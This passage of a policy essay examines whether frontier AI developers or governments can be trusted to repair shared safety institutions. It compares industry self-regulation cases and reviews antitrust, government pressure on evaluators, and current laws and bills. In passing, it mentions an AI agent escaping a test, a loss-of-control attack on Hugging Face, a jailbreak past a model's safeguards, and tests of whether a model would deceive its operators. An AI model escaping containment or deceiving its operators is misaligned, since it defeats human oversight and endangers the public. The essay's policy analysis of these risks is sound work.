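The experiment was also not self-regulation, because the state's pollution board took part from the start and had the power to act against a plant whose honest readings were too high. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research, says courts had long monitored pollution control in Gujarat, and even the industries and the auditors broadly agreed the old system was failing. In January 2015 the board wrote random assignment and double-checking into its rules.

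### What the better cases had in common

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose penalties. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, makes similar points and recommends a forum where members can revise the rules. The cases suggest five conditions, but comparing two industries can't show that each is necessary.

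| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities | Six in their main joint body |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes, and shared liability | Partly |
| Visible failure | Emissions public, effort hidden | Expert inspectors visit every plant | Outsiders see inside some companies |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Loss of insurance, disclosure to the regulator | None known |
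| Credible state threat | Weak for many pollutants | The regulator can close a plant | Strong powers, unpredictably used |

The count of utilities comes from World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. In each industry, companies shared a reputation, so that condition can't be enough by itself. King and Lenox explain that it may even mislead, because a trade association that wants to protect its members' reputation can try to change what people think of the industry without reducing the danger.

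### How frontier developers measure up

Frontier developers' greatest advantage in repairing shared institutions is that there are few of them. Their main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how the forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund and runs its members' information-sharing agreement. Six members can monitor one another much more easily than 180 can. But xAI and the Chinese developers were not members, and a developer outside the forum can win customers from members that slow down.

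The nuclear operators had a further advantage because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation limited economic competition between them. A utility in Georgia does not lose customers to one in Ohio when inspectors delay a reactor's restart. An AI developer that delays a release for a month may lose customers to a rival, so it has more to gain from cheating on a joint rule.

Developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, as one would expect if each company thought the public might blame all of them. But a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can buy from Anthropic instead, so one developer may benefit from another's failure. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers have no duty to help pay for one another's accidents.

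Failures are hard to see. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The same is true of AI today, because some developers took weeks or months to notice what their own models had done, and no public register lets outsiders compare companies. The four assessors OpenAI admitted in November resemble INPO's inspectors, but OpenAI chose them and limits their contact with employees.

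Developers could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. The forum could pool the money for evaluations and let someone outside the industry assign the evaluators. Other evaluators could then repeat a fifth of the tests.

Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and each has its own speciality, so a purely random assignment would often send the wrong team. Test results are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, which an inspector can repeat, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its operators. Repeat tests and accuracy bonuses would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular test network.

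The forum has no known penalty for members that break a commitment. It could stop sending incident reports to a company that contributes none, but this would hurt the company only if the reports were valuable, which outsiders can't judge.

The export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the federal government can seriously harm a developer. But the threat of state action improves conduct only if companies know what would trigger it. The NRC inspected a particular plant after INPO had shared its assessment of it, but the government's own tests seem to have had little influence on the export control decision. A developer could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than good test results. The binding rules in California and the European Union are more predictable, but they have gaps.

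### How far competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead examines worries that joint safety work could restrict output, fix prices, divide the market, or pass commercially sensitive information between rivals.

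The legal risk varies a great deal with what developers want to do together.

- **Sharing lessons from an incident** carries fairly little risk if the developers leave out prices, launch dates and product plans.
- **Testing each other's models** is also possible. OpenAI and Anthropic did it in a pilot in 2025. They would still have to be careful about what they revealed of unreleased products.
- **Agreeing to pause** is much riskier. Felstead lists a joint pause as a useful form of cooperation, for example when a model crosses a danger threshold, but rivals that agree to hold back a product are restricting output whatever their motive.
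- **Punishing a member** is risky as well. King and Lenox name antitrust rules as one reason why the chemical association had so little control over its members. A company that the others expelled could complain that its rivals had combined to shut it out.

Competition law limits developers most when they agree on joint restraint or penalties, and much less when they exchange information. This is a problem because self-regulation in the chemical industry seems to have failed for lack of penalties.

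Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation, even if the companies would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines from 2000, which recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. The withdrawal did not change the statutes, but it left companies with less guidance.

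It is unclear how much cooperation this fear has prevented. Anthropic's request shows legal uncertainty, but companies also have a commercial interest in exemptions from competition law. Forum members announced their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year, both without a change in the law. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 did not raise this problem because the company decided on them without an agreement with a rival.

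If antitrust law is an obstacle, the government can reduce that obstacle without taking over the safety work. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. For example, a law Congress passed in 1984 limits the liability of companies that notify the government of a joint research venture to actual damages in an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. A binding safety rule would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

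### The case for waiting, and what would refute it

The best case for leaving repair to developers starts with their knowledge. World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, sets out the argument that a government body could never match the depth of expertise of nuclear power and oil drilling companies. That argument applies at least as well to AI. Frontier developers are few, and in 2026 they disclosed incidents and paused training although no law required it. The accident study of Responsible Care gives some reason to think an industry can reduce failures that hurt its own members, even with weak rules.

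An AI agent's escape from a test is a failure of that kind. It exposes the developer to lawsuits and lost customers, and may force the developer to stop work. Developers therefore have good reason to share what they learn from such escapes, and a legislature could reasonably give them time to do so. This matches the case in the five-developer example where each developer gains enough to pay its share.

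The argument is much weaker for dangers that fall mostly on outsiders, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital, and for published evaluations, whose readers are mostly outsiders. These cases are more like emissions, which Responsible Care did not reduce.

Developers also cannot restore an institution that a government has silenced, but they could reduce the loss. The US centre still tests their models, and a developer could publish what the centre told it about its own model, unless their agreement or security rules forbid this.

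Anyone who recommends waiting should say in advance what would prove them wrong. King and Lenox's statistical method requires hundreds of companies, so with six or seven developers the evidence has to come from particular events. The clearest evidence against waiting would be if one developer found a dangerous flaw in its test procedures and told nobody, and the same flaw caused an incident at another developer months later. A similar failure led to aviation reporting. Sharing such lessons is the easiest part of the repair because every developer gains from it, so developers who can't manage that are unlikely to manage anything that reduces their sales.

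A second refutation would be a signatory openly missing the White House accord's deadlines while the others neither penalise it nor report it to anyone who could.

Repeat tests could provide the third. Suppose evaluators whom the developers did not choose repeated 20 evaluations and found serious flaws that five of the original reports had missed. Some misses are inevitable when tests are difficult, but misses in a quarter of the reports would be hard to excuse, particularly if the missed flaws were the ones that would most hurt the developers' sales.

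The opposite results would strengthen the case for leaving developers alone. For example, the forum might cut off a member that withheld its reports, and the member might then start contributing. Outsiders can see any of these results only if developers disclose when they found each flaw and whom they told, so a legislature that agrees to wait should ask for those records in return.

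## Whether government can be trusted with the repair

Developers may fail to repair an institution that everyone needs, but this does not show that a government would succeed. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares a real market with an ideal government rather than a real one.

The risk that officials might silence the evaluators can cancel the advantage of a state scheme, as some invented figures show. Suppose weaker testing costs the public $30 million per release, and developers left to themselves would recover $10 million of it. A state scheme would recover $20 million and cost $5 million to run, for a net gain of $15 million. If officials silenced the evaluators, the scheme would recover nothing and still cost $5 million. A one-in-four chance of that would reduce the scheme's expected net gain to $10 million, the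 same amount developers would recover without it.

### The September request

The White House's request of September 2026 is the best documented case of a government interfering with another country's evaluation body. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly also among the officials who told the US centre in June to stop publishing.

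A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown security flaws threatens anyone who has not yet used it to check their own systems. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Australia had disclosed the break-in at its health data portal only the day before. The official also said that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

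But the British institute could test Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That model also went only to selected US organisations after a US review.

| Date in 2026 | Event | British testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations | No |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
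| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unconfirmed |
| September 24 | Politico reports the request | |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it | |
| October 12 | The UK's AI minister says the institute is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | |

The 17 days are counted from one newspaper report to the other. The date of the request is not public, so the interruption may have lasted longer. If the request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a second-hand account of a Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected this was the reason but had no confirmation. Astra is evidence against that explanation, unless US agencies had already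 finished with that model.

It is also unclear how many models the institute missed. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which suggests that the institute also missed Opus 5.5. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

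The reversal seems to have come from diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for it and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither article describes anything that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

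### How the case fares as a public harm

The test for public harm requires usefulness, decline, the lack of a substitute, a public loss and a wrong. The institute's usefulness is fairly well established. In July, Anthropic relied partly on the institute's tests to describe what Opus 5 could do in a cyberattack. Between July and September, the institute lost at least one model.

US agencies were only a partial substitute, because the American centre was publishing nothing.

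The size of the public loss depends on facts that the British government does not disclose. In the earlier example, one missed model would cost $15 million if a second evaluator was already at work, and four missed models without one would cost $120 million. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The loss from Mythos 5.1 was probably small because nobody in Britain could use it, although an attacker abroad with access could have used it against British systems.

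The last condition is that someone did wrong. Anthropic is not known to have broken a promise, and it is hard to blame if it withheld the model at its own government's request. The officials are easier to blame, because they blocked help that the institute wanted and developers had been giving. Whether they did wrong depends on their reason. A short delay to let US agencies patch their systems first would be defensible, but a private request with no known end date is much less so.

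The known facts do not prove the case. The institute is known to have missed one model, access returned within weeks, and nobody has identified a flaw that slipped through. The episode is closer to a near-miss, and it deserves attention for the same reason near-misses in aviation do. A permanent ban would probably have met every condition.

### Power without a published standard

OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have refused the September request, but three months earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer.

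In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. Minval Politika reports that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the controls and that the models were off the global market for several weeks. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, a peer claimed that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to act. The minister said the UK institute had examined both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Commission responded that security was a common problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

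No published standard explained when a model would face such an order. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process", in which laboratories would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The executive order said this would not become a licensing regime. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the promised framework did not yet exist at the time.

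The US government asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch, the first time it had made such a request of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to release the model only to government-approved partners, but objected at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

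*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports, citing a source, that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. Yet Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request. The difference could be innocent, since Anthropic's models were already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, or it could reflect the administration's reported feud with Anthropic. A published standard would let outsiders judge which explanation is right by checking whether equally dangerous models are treated the same way.

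The arrangements that followed were not much clearer. Officials met technology leaders on August 4 to finish a security review for models before release, but it was uncertain whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The review covers only "closed" models, which developers control and can withdraw. This is an odd limit for a safety rule, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The government had also begun deciding which organisations received early access to the strongest models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

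Defenders of the June directive can say that speed matters. If criminals can get past the safeguards of a model that finds unknown security flaws, a government that spent a year writing a rule would deserve blame. But officials can write a standard in advance and apply it within an hour. Food inspectors work this way when they close a contaminated factory.

### Why rules for developers would not have helped

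In September at least one developer seems to have withheld its model because a government asked. An American law requiring tests by US agencies would not have helped, since developers could have obeyed it and still shut out the British institute. A British law requiring access would have given developers conflicting instructions from two governments, and they would probably have followed the government that had recently taken two models off the market.

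Preventing a repeat therefore requires legal limits on officials. The law could require any request to withhold a model from an evaluator to be in writing, name the official responsible and give a reason. The request could lapse after, say, 14 days unless a more senior official renewed it. If the reason was too sensitive to publish, the official could give it to a congressional committee. These limits would also help a company that wanted to resist a request, because a private request gives it no formal decision to challenge in court.

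WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes a post in which President Trump takes the opposite view, that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A capable president could respond to a new danger faster than a legislature, but the evaluation bodies have to work under every president, and the limits hinder a good one very little.

### Capture by companies

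Officials can also serve the companies they regulate. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warns that organisations with economic or political power can shape safety rules to suit their own interests. For instance, an established developer might welcome an expensive test that a new rival cannot afford.

AI regulators are especially exposed to industry influence because they rely on what developers report or volunteer. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that agencies generally lack the computing power and technical staff to evaluate frontier models themselves, and the legal authority to demand what they need. The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, also lobbied successfully to weaken the EU's requirements for foundation models.

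This is a strong objection to a regulator with broad discretion and a small staff. It is a weaker argument for the present arrangement, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see a model already depends on that company. A legal right of access would remove one of the company's ways to apply pressure. It would not stop evaluators from hoping for a job there, which calls for ordinary conflict-of-interest rules.

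### Findings that suit the government

Politicians can distort an evaluation body's work by silencing the body or by choosing what the public hears from it. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a dangerous tipping point. He wants to make AI safety the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20. The same day, he asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter used to brief him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

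Publishing the letter was better than hiding it, but it is unclear whether the prime minister would have asked for a reassuring letter to be made public that afternoon. The institute believed, but was not certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A politician who needs an international agreement has a strong incentive to leave out that uncertainty, although Burnham did include it.

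The usual protection is a fixed timetable. National statistics offices announce the publication date of an unemployment figure before anyone knows whether it will please the government. An evaluation body could publish a report a set number of days after each major model release, and use a separate process to remove instructions that would help an attacker.

Closeness to ministers can also weaken an evaluator's accountability to everyone else. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. This is a minor failure, but Parliament needs to be able to meet the institute to check on its work.

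### Immature tests and smaller companies

A law can stay in force after the science behind it is out of date. If a law had required the quick biology tests that became too easy for Anthropic's models, developers would still have to run them, even though the results are no longer enough to determine how dangerous a model is.

Lawmakers can avoid locking outdated tests into law by requiring a developer to answer a question, such as whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and letting specialists choose the method. They can also give the requirement an expiry date. Leaving the method to specialists gives them more discretion, which increases the risk of capture. Flexibility still seems the better choice, provided the specialists publish their methods and reasons, because tests that stop working are already a known problem and the risk of capture can be reduced.

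Testing rules also burden small companies more than large ones, because much of the cost is fixed. A full evaluation costing $5 million would take 10% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. A rule confined to frontier models would spare most small companies, since few of them build such models. Exempting the few that do would leave the public exposed to models just as dangerous as a large company's, so it would be better to pay for their tests with public money or a levy on the industry.

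### Compelled speech

In the United States, a duty to publish safety information may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require plain facts in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make a lawyer disclose in his advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

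Courts are much less tolerant when the government makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, it reached a similar conclusion about a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content.

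A report that an agent entered a named system on a certain date is close to plain fact. A published judgement that a model could cause a catastrophe is more like an opinion, so a developer could plausibly challenge a law requiring one. The government could answer that the judgement concerns how a product behaves, not what other people may say. Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising, so the outcome of a challenge is hard to predict. Letting inspectors test a model raises less of a speech problem, because they write the findings instead of the developer.

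The First Amendment gives the American centre little protection, however, because its official reports are the government's own speech, and the White House can generally decide what they contain. A private evaluator has much stronger protection against an order to keep quiet. If Congress wants the centre's findings to reach the public, it will have to pass a law requiring their publication.

### Private governance

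Some people who doubt both developers and governments want private organisations to do the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. In their scheme, the government decides the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

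Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, prefers a voluntary version. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. This would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny without being ordered to, but people injured by a customer's misuse of a model would lose a possible claim against its developer.

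A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, draws on similar ideas. According to Transformer, it would have the US centre license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Each frontier company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

These proposals deal well with immature tests, since a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a legislature, but they deal less well with capture. A private regulator competing for a developer's business would be tempted to be lenient, as were the auditors in Gujarat who were chosen and paid by the plants they inspected. The remedy tried there was to assign auditors at random and pay them from pooled fees. Doing the same with private regulators would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to improve methods.

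A system of several licensed regulators would still require trust in government, which would issue the licences and could threaten a regulator that embarrassed it. But the system would make interference more visible, because withdrawing a licence is a formal act that a court can review. Silencing several organisations would also take more effort than privately pressuring one agency.

### Is a given government fit for the task?

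The following questions apply to any government that asks for power over shared safety institutions. The answers describe the American and British governments in early December 2026.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Has it published the conditions under which it will restrict a model or an evaluator? | No for the June directive or the September request | It has little power to restrict either |
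| Do its instructions name an official, a reason and an end date? | The September request became public through the press | No comparable instruction known |
| Can its evaluators publish findings that embarrass it? | The centre publishes nothing | The institute publishes, but ministers can influence the timing |
| Does it treat companies that pose the same danger alike? | Doubtful | No known complaint |
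| Can a court or legislature examine what it did? | Hard when officials only make a request | Yes, though one committee struggled to get a meeting |
| Does it have the skill, money and legal access to do the work? | Skilled staff, little money, voluntary access | Skilled staff and money, voluntary access |

The British government is the better candidate for more power, and its institute most needs a legal right to access models. But most of the companies it would need to compel are American, so a British statute might achieve little without the US government's consent.

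The American government has the opposite problem. It can take a model off the market within hours, but it has not shown that it will use that power consistently or let its evaluators speak. Congress would have good reason to limit officials' power over evaluators before expanding their power over developers, or at least to do both in the same law. In the meantime, even a government that falls short on several of these questions can do useful things, such as paying for independent tests whose results it has no right to edit.

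## Choosing a legal remedy

The right remedy depends on whether a participant withdrew, a participant broke a commitment, someone corrupted the information, or someone suppressed the work. If two remedies would repair the damage, the state should choose the less coercive one, because those who want coercion bear the burden of proof.

### Seven remedies in order of coercion

The table rates how much each remedy can do about each kind of weakening.

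| Remedy | Withdrawal | Broken commitment | Corrupted information | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Statutory independence for evaluators | None | None | Some | Much |
| Protection for whistleblowers and reporters | None | Some | Much | Some |
| Mandatory incident reports | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Mandatory access and audits | Much | Much | Some | None |
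| Liability | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Licensing or power to stop a release | Some | Some | None | None |

Public money can pay a second evaluator to repeat doubtful tests, or a private one to publish what a government body may not. The Great American AI Act, which two House members released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have authorised $100 million a year for the US centre from 2027 through 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times the centre's present budget, though an authorisation only allows Congress to provide the money in a later spending law. If the centre spent all of it on testing ten models a year, testing each model would cost $10 million. In the earlier example, testing at that cost was worthwhile only when the chance of a serious flaw exceeded about 1.3%. More funding would not increase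 the number of models tested before release if evaluators still couldn't get access to them.

A statute could make an evaluation body more independent by requiring it to publish on a fixed timetable, protecting its director from dismissal and making officials put instructions in writing. These measures cost little, but they take some control away from an elected president, who may have a good reason to hold back a finding. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer protection agency from dismissal by the president. A duty to publish is therefore legally safer than protecting the director.

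A body established by law can still lack independence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have established the US centre under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. A centre that was independent in name only might publish its reports on time but include fewer serious findings than the British institute publishes about the same models.

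Whistleblower protection matters most when a company gives false information, because an employee may be the only person who knows that evaluators received a safer model than customers did. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law probably would not have protected the researchers OpenAI dismissed for their contacts with METR. If the list were extended, companies would lose some control over trade secrets. If the protection failed, employees would report little to regulators while journalists and victims kept uncovering problems.

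Mandatory incident reporting requires a developer to disclose failures but leaves it free to build and sell. The main burden is staff time, unless the law defines an incident so broadly that serious reports get lost among trivial ones. The definition can also be too narrow. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why California officials did not consider the attack on Hugging Face reportable. A reporting law is failing if officials keep learning of incidents from the news.

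Giving auditors a legal right of access means the developer can no longer withdraw it. It also puts more people in a position to leak or steal a model, and someone has to pay the auditors. An audit can fail because the auditor checked documents instead of the model, or was lenient in the hope that the company would hire it again. Repeat tests would reveal these failures by finding serious flaws that the first audit missed.

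Liability works less directly, by giving developers that expect to pay for damage a reason to let outsiders find flaws first. Two bills, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Liability also adds legal fees and insurance premiums, and leads companies not to sell some useful products. It fails when victims cannot prove the cause of their losses or the company cannot pay. Signs of failure would include large losses with few successful claims, and insurers charging careful and careless developers the same premium.

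Under licensing, a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas an official seeking a stop order must show that the model is dangerous. Licensing is therefore more coercive, and it delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Neither helps an evaluation body unless the state requires outside testing before release. A power to stop releases can fail if officials use it against companies they dislike and so treat equally dangerous models differently. It can also fail if evaluators report grave dangers and officials issue no order.

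Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The bill would be hard to justify as a way to repair shared institutions, because it would stop developers that cooperate with evaluators as well as those that don't, so its supporters have to argue that the technology itself is dangerous.

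### Laws in force or about to begin

The European Union, California and New York have the best-known binding rules for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Incident deadline | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations) | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | European Commission: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
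| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Keep a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, usually use outside evaluators | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No penalty of its own, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State attorney general: $1 million per violation |
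| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State attorney general: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The penalties differ most. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. The smaller fine may still matter if there are many violations or the publicity is bad, but a developer in a close race could treat it as a minor business expense.

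SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, so breaking its own commitment violates state law. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law would have made a secret breach of Anthropic's old pledge to pause illegal, but it would not have stopped the company from openly dropping the pledge.

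Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes as closely related to California's and New York's. Two other California measures concern the people who check developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-designated private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 centres on a state register of AI auditors. A register can help buyers identify an auditor with a record of misconduct, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor.

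### The federal bills

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It contains the safety provisions of their June draft, which they split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

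The bill has three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year.
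- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain a licensed "independent verification organization" that can see unredacted records at any time.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable.

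A developer can meet the standard that verifiers apply without adopting safeguards that are clearly worth their cost. Verifiers must judge whether the developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion in benefits and has an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion, which a $50 million safeguard would cut to $200 million. Any sensible regulator would demand the safeguard, but the model meets the bill's standard without it. Congress could close this gap by also requiring any precaution that costs much less than the harm it prevents.

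The rules for verifiers are more promising. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license only organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry, and would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it may also tempt them to recommend every conceivable repair to protect their licences.

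The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

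These limits are a large improvement on the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 without a published standard. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still cite a different ground, such as export control. The limits also would not cover a private request to withhold a model from British testers, like the one in September, because such a request is not an emergency order.

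The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is much narrower. Developers would have seven days after discovering a dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which models the law covers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that the department would have to pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders within 48 hours. This would make it harder for officials to suppress a report, but the seven-day deadline would do little about slow detection because it starts only when the developer discovers the problem.

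Neither bill had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which prevents states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them add to the federal minimum. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

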